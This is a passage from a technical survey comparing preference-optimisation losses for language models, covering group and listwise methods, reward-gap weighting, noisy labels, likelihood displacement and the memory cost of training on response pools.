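| MPO with deviation weights (SWEPO) | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

The last row uses ground-truth anchoring, which adds a known correct solution to each pool and ranks it above every response that scores worse. Liu and colleagues report that this version leads the best competitor by 3.47 points on MATH-500 and 4.80 on APPS. The other methods in the table didn't have those solutions, so it is fairer to compare them with unanchored GraphDPO, which leads by 1.1 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on MATH-500 and 4.0 on APPS.

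Liu and colleagues describe the anchored lead on GSM8K as about 14 standard deviations, but this counts only variation between training runs. The standard error from the choice of test questions is about 0.7 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, about 1.5 on MATH-500 and about 1.4 on APPS. Only the APPS result is clearly larger than this error.

Anchoring helps most when there are few responses. On GSM8K it added 3.0 points with two responses per prompt but only 0.3 with eight. Adding the same solutions to PRO didn't improve its score (88.3 with them, 88.7 without), so the extra data alone doesn't explain GraphDPO's lead over PRO.

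GraphDPO trains on up to eight responses and DPO on two, so a comparison between them reflects both the loss and the number of responses. PRO and MPO use the same responses as GraphDPO, so comparisons with them better isolate the effect of the loss. In these experiments, PRO is GraphDPO with a complete ranking instead of layers, and it scores 3.6 to 5.1 points lower than GraphDPO.

A smaller experiment shows the harm of training on ties most directly. With two responses per prompt, PRO and GraphDPO have the same loss whenever one answer is correct and the other incorrect. They differ only when the answers tie, in which case PRO trains on an invented preference and GraphDPO skips the pair. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%. Each method was trained only once, but the result is good evidence that false comparisons can hurt performance.

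When answers are either right or wrong, MPO and GraphDPO treat ties the same way, by putting the answers into two groups. In each comparison, both divide the downward push among the wrong answers in proportion to exp(sⱼ). GraphDPO raises each correct answer separately, with more weight on those the model ranks low. It scores 2.4 points higher than MPO on GSM8K and 2.9 points higher on MATH-500, which fits the concern that MPO does too little to raise low-ranked correct answers. The gap may also arise because the two losses weight prompts differently. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, for example, the total push at the start of training is 0.25 for MPO and 0.67 for GraphDPO.

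Deviation weights can't emphasise individual responses here, because all correct answers have the same reward and so do all incorrect ones. With absolute deviations, the weights only change how much each prompt counts, giving more weight to prompts where most answers are correct. The 1.3-point gain from these weights on GSM8K therefore can't come from emphasising outliers.

It is also unclear how much GraphDPO gains from having more than two layers. GSM8K and MATH-500 allow only two. APPS allows up to eleven, based on the share of tests a program passes. But in a sample of 400 problems, the untrained model's eight programs formed three or more layers on only 17.8% of the problems. On 53%, all eight programs tied.

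Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model grows with depth, from 16.8 points on problems with two layers to 36.2 on those with at least four. But the "two-layer" group has 329 problems, about 212 of which must have only one layer. Some of these have little room for improvement because every program already passes, and others may be too hard for the model. The deepest group has only 13 problems. More importantly, the analysis doesn't include another loss, so it can't show that the layers caused the improvement. The experiments also lack a comparison with averaged Softmax-DPO or a plain all-pairs loss, which would help. In separate tests, Leng and colleagues found that several group losses performed similarly.

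### MPO's own results and bias bound

Gupta and colleagues' most useful comparison uses UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models that started from the same kind of fine-tuning.

| Training | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| Best response against the other three | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
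| MPO with deviation weights | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The last three rows use the same responses, so they differ only in the loss and the groups. Softmax-DPO, which sets the best response against the other three, does no better than DPO on average. Deviation weights add 1.9 and 1.7 points to MPO. They also helped two instruction-tuned models, by 1.3 and 3.1 points. Each difference is uncertain, since Gupta and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 for the instruction-tuned models, but all four are positive. On Arena-Hard, however, the weighted version scored 12.8 and 18.5, almost the same as DPO's 12.7 and 18.5.

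When the instruction-tuned Llama generates its own responses, MPO has a larger advantage, scoring 49.0% to DPO's 40.3%. But Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from the SimPO paper instead of training DPO on their own scored responses. The SimPO developers' other DPO result for this model, 48.2%, is close to MPO's, so most of the apparent gain may come from the data or the scorer.

Gupta and colleagues also state that with MPO, "alignment bias" falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of preferred responses per prompt. This bias is the difference between the average of some attribute, such as length, in the trained model's responses and its average among all acceptable responses. They prove that the attribute's average over k random acceptable responses approaches its average over all of them as k grows, then assume that the trained model reproduces the sample average.

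The proof depends entirely on that assumption and never uses the MPO loss, so the same argument would apply to supervised fine-tuning on k good responses. The assumption fits MPO poorly, because MPO concentrates on the preferred responses to which the model already gives high probability. The bias is also an average of errors over all prompts, so with many prompts it would be small even for k = 1.

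### Choosing a subset of the pool

A large pool of responses may contain many near-copies, and training on the whole pool takes a lot of compute. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the highest-scoring response and chooses k others as the rejected responses. Its loss is like Softmax-DPO's, but without a reference model and with an added term based on the reward scores.

They propose three ways to choose the rejected responses. The simplest takes the k lowest-scoring responses, which are E and F in the example when k = 2. Another represents each response as a vector that captures its meaning, groups the vectors into k clusters, and takes the lowest-scoring response from each. If the clusters were {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, it would choose D and F. Clustering covers more kinds of mistake, but it can reject a good response. If B and C formed their own cluster, it would reject C,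 which the judge scored 6.

The third method, Opt-Select, chooses the set S of k rejected responses that minimises

Σᵢ exp(mean reward − rewardᵢ) · (distance from i to the nearest member of S)

Lowering one response's probability should also lower that of similar responses, so it helps to reject responses that lie close to as many bad ones as possible. Gupta and colleagues prove that this choice maximises expected reward if a response's probability can't exceed a constant times its distance from any response with zero probability. That limit also applies to good responses, so rejecting a near-copy of the best response would limit the best one's probability.

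The weights also differ little between good and bad responses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible response counts at most e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the best. Opt-Select therefore depends mainly on how the responses cluster and only weakly on their quality. With Llama 8B, AMPO did better on AlpacaEval than SimPO, which trains on pairs, but the two methods differ in their loss and number of responses as well as in their selection rule.

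## Weighting pairs by reward gap, and the risk of wrong labels

Researchers call a loss "margin-aware" if it gives more weight either to pairs that the model gets wrong, which depends on the policy margin, or to pairs whose responses differ greatly in quality, which depends on the reward gap. In the six-response example, these two weightings rank the nine cross pairs in opposite orders, apart from ties, with A–F at one end and C–D at the other.

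A wide reward gap can matter because confusing an excellent answer with a terrible one is worse than confusing two mediocre ones. The label is also more reliable when the gap is wide. Suppose again that quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. For two random responses, the label is right 60% of the time when their scores differ by 0.5, 84% when they differ by 2, and 98% when they differ by 4.

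### Multiplying the loss

The simplest method multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that grows with its reward gap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, use

ω = 1 + λ · (reward gap) / (average gap in the batch)

They illustrate the need for weighting with two pairs whose reward gaps are 0.01 and 10, which ordinary preference training treats alike. If these were the only pairs in the batch and λ were 1, their multipliers would be 1.002 and 2.998. The second pair's gap is a thousand times wider, but the pair gets only about three times the weight because the constant 1 in the multiplier keeps near-ties in training.

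The networks in these experiments learn to solve routing and packing problems, where a program can compute every reward exactly. In one problem, the network chooses which stops to visit to collect the most prizes within a travel limit. With 100 stops, the size used in training, the networks trained with and without weighting collected almost the same amount (33.29 and 33.26). With 500 stops and no further training, the weighted version collected 74.9 and the unweighted one 35.7.

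The multiplier may not deserve all the credit. The tested version also adds each pair's loss with the labels reversed, at a weight of 1. For a single pair with margin m, the total is

−ω log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

This is lowest at m = log ω, which gives target margins of 0.002 and 1.10 for the two illustrative pairs. Unlike ordinary preference training, the method stops pushing two responses apart once their margin reaches a target that depends on their reward gap. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of these targets from the effect of the weights.

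For language models, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrow a multiplier called LambdaLoss from research on search engines. If ψ is a response's reward score on a scale from 0 to 1, and its rank is its current position when the model orders the pool by implicit score, the multiplier is

Δᵢⱼ = |2^ψᵢ − 2^ψⱼ| · |1/log(1 + rankᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rankⱼ)|

The product measures how much a standard ranking score would change if the two responses swapped places. The first factor grows with the reward gap. The second is large when one response is near the top of the model's ranking and the other is far below.

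Liu and colleagues compared the LambdaLoss multiplier with equal weights on all pairs, using the same DPO loss. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) with eight responses per prompt, and a separate language model judged how often each trained model's output beat a reference text. The multiplier raised this rate from 67.1% to 68.3% on summaries and from 44.8% to 47.9% on dialogues. The margins of error are about one point, so only the dialogue gain is clear.

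People also picked the best output from among these and a Plackett-Luce model's. They chose the LambdaLoss summary 40% of the time and the equal-weights summary 19% of the time. For dialogues, the figures were 27% and 20%. Making either factor of the multiplier constant gave worse results, so both the reward gap and the model's own ranking seem to help here.

### Requiring a wider margin

A multiplier has little effect on a pair once the model has learned it, because it scales a weight that is already small. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead subtract an offset from the policy margin:

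L = −log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α · f(reward gap)

Here f is any increasing function and α sets the strength. The gradient weight becomes σ(Δ − m), which falls to one half when the margin m reaches the offset Δ, instead of when it reaches zero. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows past the offset, so the offset delays the slowdown rather than setting a fixed target.

The formula follows from an interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model. If each implicit score receives an independent Gumbel-distributed error, the preferred response has the higher resulting score with probability σ(m), and its score is higher by more than Δ with probability σ(m − Δ).

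The next table shows how the methods divide the gradient among the nine cross pairs. It uses λ = 1 for the simple multiplier, the judge's scores divided by 10 for LambdaLoss, and an offset of one quarter of the reward gap.

| Pair | Reward gap | All-pairs loss | Simple multiplier | LambdaLoss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 8 | 3% | 4% | 17% | 8% |
| B–F | 7 | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| A–E | 6 | 6% | 8% | 25% | 9% |
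| C–F | 5 | 10% | 11% | 1% | 11% |
| A–D | 5 | 10% | 11% | 23% | 11% |
| B–E | 5 | 11% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| B–D | 4 | 16% | 16% | 10% | 13% |
| C–E | 3 | 16% | 14% | 2% | 12% |
| C–D | 2 | 21% | 16% | 11% | 14% |

The simple multiplier and the offset still give C–D more weight than A–F, as DPO does, but they make the weights more even, because a larger reward gap raises a pair's weight while a larger policy margin lowers it. LambdaLoss gives 65% of the weight to the three pairs that contain A, although the model already ranks A first.

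Amini and colleagues tested the offset by training GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews and, in a separate experiment, by steering generated text away from toxic content. They compared runs by average reward and drift from the original model, and counted a run as best if no other run beat it on both. For film reviews, the offset method produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the best runs with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 training pairs, respectively. For toxicity, it produced 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs but 57% with 10,000. These shares don't measure the size of the improvements. The reward function that set the offsets also scored the results, so the training labels were guaranteed to agree with the test.

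### Soft targets

A soft target gives every response in the pool a share of the credit, without dividing the pool into preferred and rejected groups. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), which introduces a method called InfoNCA, the target share is

tᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

where r is the reward score and α sets how evenly the credit spreads. The formula answers a guessing problem. If one response in the pool came from the ideal model and the rest came from the reference model, tᵢ would be the probability that response i was the one from the ideal model.

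The model's own share is pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where s is the implicit score, and the loss is −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ. This loss pushes each response up by tᵢ − pᵢ, or down if the model already gives it too large a share. In the example with α = 2, the pushes are +0.12 for A, +0.13 for B, +0.03 for C, −0.17 for D, −0.08 for E and −0.03 for F.

Training stops when the shares match, which happens when the margin between any two responses' implicit scores equals their reward gap divided by α. For α = 2, the target margin is 4 for A–F and 1 for C–D. An all-pairs loss would keep widening both margins past these targets.

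Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, use the same kind of loss when a dataset rates responses on several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. They build a separate target for each quality, then combine them with weights that add up to one:

target = Σₖ λₖ · (target for quality k)

Their method raised the average score on six multiple-choice tests over DPO for all four models they tried:

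| Model | DPO | Mixed soft targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen, 1.8B | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 60.5 | 61.5 |

DPO used pairs while the new method used whole pools, so the gains don't isolate the effect of soft targets. The finished model also has no setting for the weights λ, although Sun and colleagues say users can change them after training to suit their preferences. The model never receives λ as an input, and because the loss is linear in the target, training on randomly drawn weights is the same on average as training on one average target.

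The LiPO experiments also tested a soft target that set each response's share in proportion to its score, without the exponential. On the same pools, it won 58.6% of comparisons on summaries and 28.9% on dialogues, far below the equal-weights DPO loss. The scores were average win rates against the rest of the pool, so even a response that beat all seven others would get a target share of only about 23%. InfoNCA's exponential can give the top response a much larger share, so this result is stronger evidence against the proportional formula than against soft targets in general.

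### Keeping narrow gaps on purpose

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* argues for narrow gaps in the second of its two training phases. The first phase teaches a model which strategy suits a problem, using wide gaps between strategies. The second compares solutions that use the same strategy, mostly a flawed original and the model's repaired version. These close comparisons should teach the model to notice small errors in a proof or calculation.

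The paper describes the second phase as prioritising gaps below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 25% of the pairs in its reported mixture have gaps that narrow. Another 30% have gaps from 0.15 to 0.30, and 45% have gaps of at least 0.30. The average gap is 0.244, wider than the 0.15 to 0.20 that uniform sampling would give.

On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, the second phase raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 66.1% to 69.8%. That gain reflects the whole phase, including the repaired solutions. A better test would vary only the share of narrow gaps.

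Another experiment suggests that learning fine distinctions takes a lot of data. With a quarter of the second-phase data, the same model trained with the new method ranked 45.6% of held-out pairs correctly, against 46.8% for ordinary DPO. With all the data, the new method reached 58.9% and ordinary DPO 56.4%. A 7-billion-parameter judge supplied the scores, so some of the narrow-gap labels are probably wrong.

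### Small mistakes and gross ones

How much a wrong label matters depends on which pair it affects. Suppose the judge swapped the scores of C and D, so that D deserves the 6 and C the 4. Then C–D is the only one of the nine cross pairs with a wrong label, since A and B are still better than D, and C is still better than E and F.

A large scoring error does more damage. Suppose the judge swapped the scores of A and F, perhaps because it was impressed by F's formatting and misread A. F then joins the preferred group, A joins the rejected group, and all five pairs that contain either of them are wrong. The table shows how much of the gradient weight goes to wrong pairs in each case, using the implicit scores from the example.

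| Method | C and D confused | A and F swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst pair | 0% | 100% |
| Hardest pair | 100% | 100% |
| Smooth pseudo-pair, τ = 1 | 34% | 81% |
| All-pairs loss | 21% | 64% |
| All-pairs loss multiplied by reward gap | 10% | 77% |
| Equal weight on every pair | 11% | 56% |

Weighting pairs by reward gap halves the influence of the small mistake but increases the influence of the gross one. It assumes that a wide gap means a reliable label, which is false for the scoring errors that best-versus-worst selection tends to pick out. The smooth pseudo-pair does worse than the all-pairs loss in both cases because it puts more weight on pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels.

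Soft targets limit the damage from small mistakes in another way. At α = 2, InfoNCA would push C above D only until the margin reached 1, but it would still push F above A by 4 if the judge had swapped their scores.

These percentages also assume the model has learned enough to disagree with the false labels. When all implicit scores are zero, C–D gets 11% of the weight under both the all-pairs loss and the smooth pseudo-pair. Its share grows as the other pairs teach the model that D is better. If C really were better, the same growth would help correct the model's mistake.

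### Tilting the average

The tilted loss, which links the all-pairs loss to the smooth pseudo-pair, can also discount high-loss pairs instead of stressing them:

(1/t) · log mean exp(t · loss)

A positive t gives more weight to high-loss pairs, and a negative t gives them less. For DPO, exp(t · loss) equals σ(m)^(−t), so a pair's gradient weight is proportional to

σ(m)^(−t) · σ(−m)

At t = 1 this is exp(−m), the weight the smooth pseudo-pair uses at τ = 1. At t = −1 it is σ(m)σ(−m), which is largest when the margin is zero and shrinks as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. The model then learns most from pairs with margins near zero and little from pairs with large margins, whether those margins agree with the label or not. In the example, the false C–D pair gets 11% of the weight, down from 21% under the all-pairs loss. With A and F swapped, the false pairs get 46%, down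 from 64%.

Distributionally robust DPO, or Dr. DPO, uses a negative tilt. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced it with the loss

L = −β′ · log mean σ(m)^(1/β′)

This is the tilted loss with t = −1/β′, and the default β′ = 1 gives t = −1. The average covers pairs from the whole dataset, or in practice a batch, so pairs from different prompts are weighted relative to each other. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the added factor as the model's current preference probability raised to the power 1/β′. A smaller β′ therefore shifts more weight to pairs whose labelled preference already has a high probability under the model.

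The word "robust" is misleading here. Robust optimisation normally prepares for the worst case by giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss. Wu and colleagues present their method in those terms, but in their own illustration, which has two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the pair with the lower loss gets practically all the weight at β′ = 0.1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that the loss is a soft minimum rather than a worst case.

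A negative tilt also changes what the model learns when people disagree. Suppose people prefer one response to another in 70% of repeated comparisons. DPO settles at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where the model's preference probability is also 70%. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 maximises the average probability the model gives the labels, so it keeps widening the margin. This is right if the other 30% are mistakes, but it makes the model overconfident if they reflect real differences in taste. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that such uncertainty is inherent in human preferences and unlikely to be removed by collecting more data.

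### Tests with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by reversing some labels in a dataset of dialogues with AI assistants. They trained Pythia-2.8B and measured how often the implicit scores ranked test pairs correctly. They also included rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO (%) | rDPO (%) | Dr. DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
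| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads at every level, but its lead grows only from 2.6 points with no flips to 3.6 points with 40% flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to mistakes in the original labels, which is plausible for this dataset. The results for the quality of generated text are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred ones more often with 40% of labels flipped (61.7%) than with none flipped (56.7%). Reversing labels shouldn't improve a model, so this measure must depend on something besides label quality.

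Yang and colleagues got a much less favourable result in an October 2026 test. They used 160,000 pairs from Reddit discussions, but trained a simple linear model on fixed text representations instead of a full language model. The table shows how far each method's preferences were from those of DPO trained on the original labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate responses. KLDPO puts more weight on pairs with above-average loss.

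| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 |

With random flips, Dr. DPO moved twice as far from the clean result as plain DPO did. KLDPO was even further away, but nearly all of that distance was present without flips, so the test doesn't show that stressing high-loss pairs made KLDPO more sensitive to wrong labels. This distance also doesn't measure response quality. Yang and colleagues tried Dr. DPO only with β′ = 1. Still, the result shows that Dr. DPO's advantage in the earlier experiments isn't guaranteed.

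The best method, rDPO, makes no attempt to identify the false pairs. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, it uses

L = [(1 − ε) · loss(m) − ε · loss(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the loss on the correct labels. Its gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so at a flip rate of ε = 0.3 it adds 0.75 to the weight of every pair. The extra push on correctly labelled pairs cancels the opposite push from the flipped ones. But Yang and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, which a real pipeline would have to estimate. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whereas judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

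### Matching the emphasis to the labels

When a program can check the answers, a high loss usually means that the model is wrong, so it makes sense to give more weight to pairs with low policy margins, through the all-pairs loss or a moderate positive tilt. The reward gap then measures how serious an error is, and a gap multiplier can help if some errors are much worse than others. If answers are only right or wrong, every pair of a right and a wrong answer has the same gap, so the multiplier doesn't change their relative weights.

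Narrow reward gaps don't weaken DPO's gradient by themselves, and widening the policy margin lowers the gradient weight. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, say that narrow gaps do weaken it. Their routing solver widens the gaps by using a search procedure to shorten one of the model's routes and preferring the shorter version. A more convincing benefit of this method is that the search accepts only routes no longer than the original, so the labels are reliable except for ties.

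With a noisy judge, the hardest-pair rule and strong positive tilts are risky, because a high loss may equally well mean that the label is wrong. A minimum reward gap or a gap multiplier reduces the influence of pairs with nearly equal rewards, and soft targets keep the model from separating the two responses in those pairs too far. None of these protects against a judge that confidently rewards the wrong thing. A second judge would be more useful for that, checking the pairs with the widest gaps, especially those the model ranks the other way. If the errors are close to random and their rate is known, the rDPO correction has the best support in the later test. A negative tilt is harder to recommend as a default, because the two sets of flipped-label experiments disagree and it also gives less weight to correct pairs that the model hasn't learned yet.

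## What using the whole pool costs

Using the whole pool has drawbacks however the loss weights its pairs. A group loss, which compares several preferred and rejected responses at once, can make good responses less likely. It also needs more memory than training on a single pair and uses computation that could go to more prompts.

### When good responses become less likely

In the six-response example, C has an implicit score of −0.5 and D has 0.4, so their margin is −0.9. Training could raise the margin to 1 by moving C up to 0.7 and D down to −0.3, or by moving C down to −2 and D down to −3. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but with β = 0.5 the second makes C only 2% as likely as it is under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

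Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using two sampled responses per prompt. But the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

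Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs that look alike to the model. Pushing down a rejected response also pushes down responses with similar internal representations, including the preferred one. If h₊ and h₋ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score is

CHES = h₊ · h₋ − ‖h₊‖²

In one experiment, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Training made the preferred responses more likely when scores were low and less likely when they were high, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted these changes.

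Training on every pair in a ranked pool would also include comparisons between two refusals, which is another argument against it. Pairing only refusals with non-refusals avoids those comparisons, and a larger pool is more likely to contain both. If a model refused every prompt 80% of the time, two samples would include both 32% of the time, and eight samples would do so 83% of the time.

### Pushing down unlikely responses

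In 2024, Ren and Sutherland described a related problem called the squeezing effect. As *MaPPO* (2025) summarises it, DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in.

A model with only a few possible outputs shows how this happens. Let πₖ be the probability of output k. A small gradient step on the outputs' raw scores that makes output r less likely changes the log-probability of any other output k in proportion to

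πₖ + πᵣ − Σⱼ πⱼ²

Suppose four outputs have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Pushing down the probability of the last output changes the log-probabilities of the other three in proportion to 0.17, −0.33 and −0.44, so only the first output becomes more likely. Pushing down the probability of the first output instead makes all three of the others more likely.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which offsets the effect while the two responses share the same preceding text. Once their wording diverges, DPO pushes the rejected response down in contexts where it pushes nothing up. The model uses the same parameters in every context, so the effects can spread to good responses.

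*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the preferred one. DPO gives these pairs a small weight, but often not small enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Yi Ren's thesis, says the effect should be weaker when the rejected responses come from the model being trained, since it is more likely to assign them a higher probability. For rejected responses from other models, the thesis proposes raising their probability before DPO begins. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes squeezing to DPO lowering the probability of rejected responses, but changes the optimiser instead of the data.

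On this account, the rejected response in the hardest pair is relatively safe to reject, while the worst response in a large pool is risky. It is less clear that rejecting many responses is worse than rejecting one, because an averaged loss divides its downward push among them, and the all-pairs loss has the same expected gradient as a random cross pair. The stronger evidence that group losses are more fragile comes from experiments.

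### Training without the NLL term

Leng and colleagues trained with and without an NLL term. The table shows average benchmark scores at the end of training with β = 2. Before preference training, Gemma scored 27.9 and Olmo 39.0.

| Loss | Gemma 4B, no NLL | Gemma 4B, NLL | Olmo 7B, no NLL | Olmo 7B, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 24.1 | 31.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Margin | 8.6 | 29.7 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
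| MPO | 15.6 | 30.3 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| All-pairs | 17.5 | 30.2 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax-DPO, averaged | 16.4 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

Without the term, every group loss collapsed on both models, while single-pair DPO lost a few points on Gemma and still improved Olmo. With the term, the reported scores on Gemma are 32.0 for the Margin loss and 31.8 for DPO. These are slightly higher than the scores in the table because Leng and colleagues use the better of two checkpoints. The Margin loss reached 32.0 after 100 of its 1,139 steps.

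The collapse on Olmo came late. After 200 or 300 steps without the term, the group losses scored between 42.2 and 46.1, while the best score for a random pair was 45.8. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse but also removed nearly all the advantage of using a group.

Measurements during the Olmo runs support the likelihood explanation. Without the NLL term, the implicit scores of preferred responses fell substantially under all four group losses, and adding the term largely prevented the drop. The offline responses also came from sixteen different models, so the model being trained probably assigned low likelihood to many of the rejected ones.

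The Margin loss pushes every rejected response down equally and did worst on both models, which fits the concern about easy negatives. But Softmax-DPO concentrates on the rejected responses that are most likely and still did slightly worse than the all-pairs loss, so easy negatives can't be the whole explanation.

The all-pairs result is the most puzzling because the all-pairs gradient has the same average direction as a random pair's. One possible reason is that common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a steadier gradient can move the model further in the same number of steps. Consistent with this, Leng and colleagues found that the group losses built wider margins than random pairs. If this is the cause, a lower learning rate might delay the collapse, but they tried only one learning rate and, without the NLL term, only β = 2.

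In online training on mathematics, where the model generates its own responses, the term helped less:

| Loss | No NLL | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax-DPO, averaged | 44.1 | 47.3 |

This agrees with the prediction that squeezing is weaker when the rejected responses come from the model itself. But these results are from each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later collapse, and several online runs without the term did collapse after initial gains.

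In the refusal experiments, adding an NLL term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate more by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. A group loss could use the same filter by dropping similar cross pairs and keeping the rest of the pool, though neither team tested this.

### Why groups need more memory

To compute a gradient, the training software runs a response through the model and stores the intermediate results, called activations. It then works backwards through them, a step called backpropagation. Ordinary DPO stores activations for two responses at a time.

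In a group loss, the push on each response depends on the scores of the others. For example, the all-pairs push on C depends on the scores of D, E and F. The simplest implementation runs the whole pool through the model and keeps all the activations until it has computed the loss. With sixteen responses of up to 8,192 tokens each, this needed more memory than Leng and colleagues' 80 GB GPUs had.

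Processing the cross pairs one at a time avoids the memory problem but repeats a lot of work. With eight preferred and eight rejected responses, each response goes through the model eight times.

Leng and colleagues avoid both problems by using the fact that responses affect each other only through their scores, which are single numbers. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run every response through the model without storing activations, and record its implicit score sᵢ.
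2. Use the scores to compute one coefficient per response, cᵢ = ∂L/∂sᵢ, where L is the group loss.
3. Run each response through the model again, this time storing its activations, and backpropagate cᵢ · sᵢ with cᵢ held fixed. Add up the gradients and update the model.

The chain rule shows that the result is the gradient of the original loss:

∇L = Σᵢ (∂L/∂sᵢ) · ∇sᵢ = Σᵢ cᵢ · ∇sᵢ

In the six-response example, the coefficients for the all-pairs loss are the pushes on A to F calculated earlier. The upward pushes get a minus sign because training lowers the loss.

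The replacement loss, Σ cᵢsᵢ, is −0.06 in this example, while the all-pairs loss is 0.52. This difference doesn't affect training, which uses only the gradient. The two losses have the same gradient only at the model's current parameters, so the software must recompute the coefficients at every step. The method also doesn't preserve second derivatives, which some less common optimisers use.

The same procedure should work for any loss that depends on the responses only through their scores or likelihoods, including Plackett-Luce and the log-sum-exp merge in RIMS.

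Leng and colleagues checked the method on a small Qwen3 model with groups of two, four and eight. Across four losses and two optimisers, the cosine similarity between the two implementations' first gradients was at least 0.96 and mostly above 0.98 (1 means identical directions). They attribute the remaining differences, which didn't grow steadily with group size, to low-precision arithmetic and the order of operations.

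### What the extra pass costs

A common rule of thumb is that working backwards costs about twice as much as running a response forwards. The efficiency tests also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, at the cost of roughly one more forward pass. Training on a response then costs about four forward passes, and scoring it without storing activations costs one. For eight preferred and eight rejected responses, this gives:

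| Implementation | Cost in forward passes | Responses in memory at once |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group together | 64 | 16 |
| One cross pair at a time | 512 | 2 |
| Separate responses with coefficients | 80 | 1 |

The coefficient method therefore adds about 25% to the cost of the simplest implementation, whereas expanding every pair multiplies it by eight.

Leng and colleagues found the same pattern in measurements with Gemma 4B and Olmo 7B on one H100 GPU. Processing the whole group together used more memory as the group grew, and often ran out with large groups or long responses. Processing pairs separately kept memory use fairly stable but was much slower. The coefficient method kept memory use nearly constant across group sizes, with a modest increase in time per step.

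These savings apply only to training. The pipeline still has to generate and score every response, and training on sixteen responses takes far more compute than training on two, even with the savings.

### Larger groups at equal steps

Leng and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt for Olmo 7B and included an NLL term in every run. With one preferred and one rejected response, all four group losses reduce to DPO, so the first row uses the random-pair DPO result at the same β.

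| Responses per prompt | Margin, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | All-pairs, β = 2 | Softmax-DPO, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
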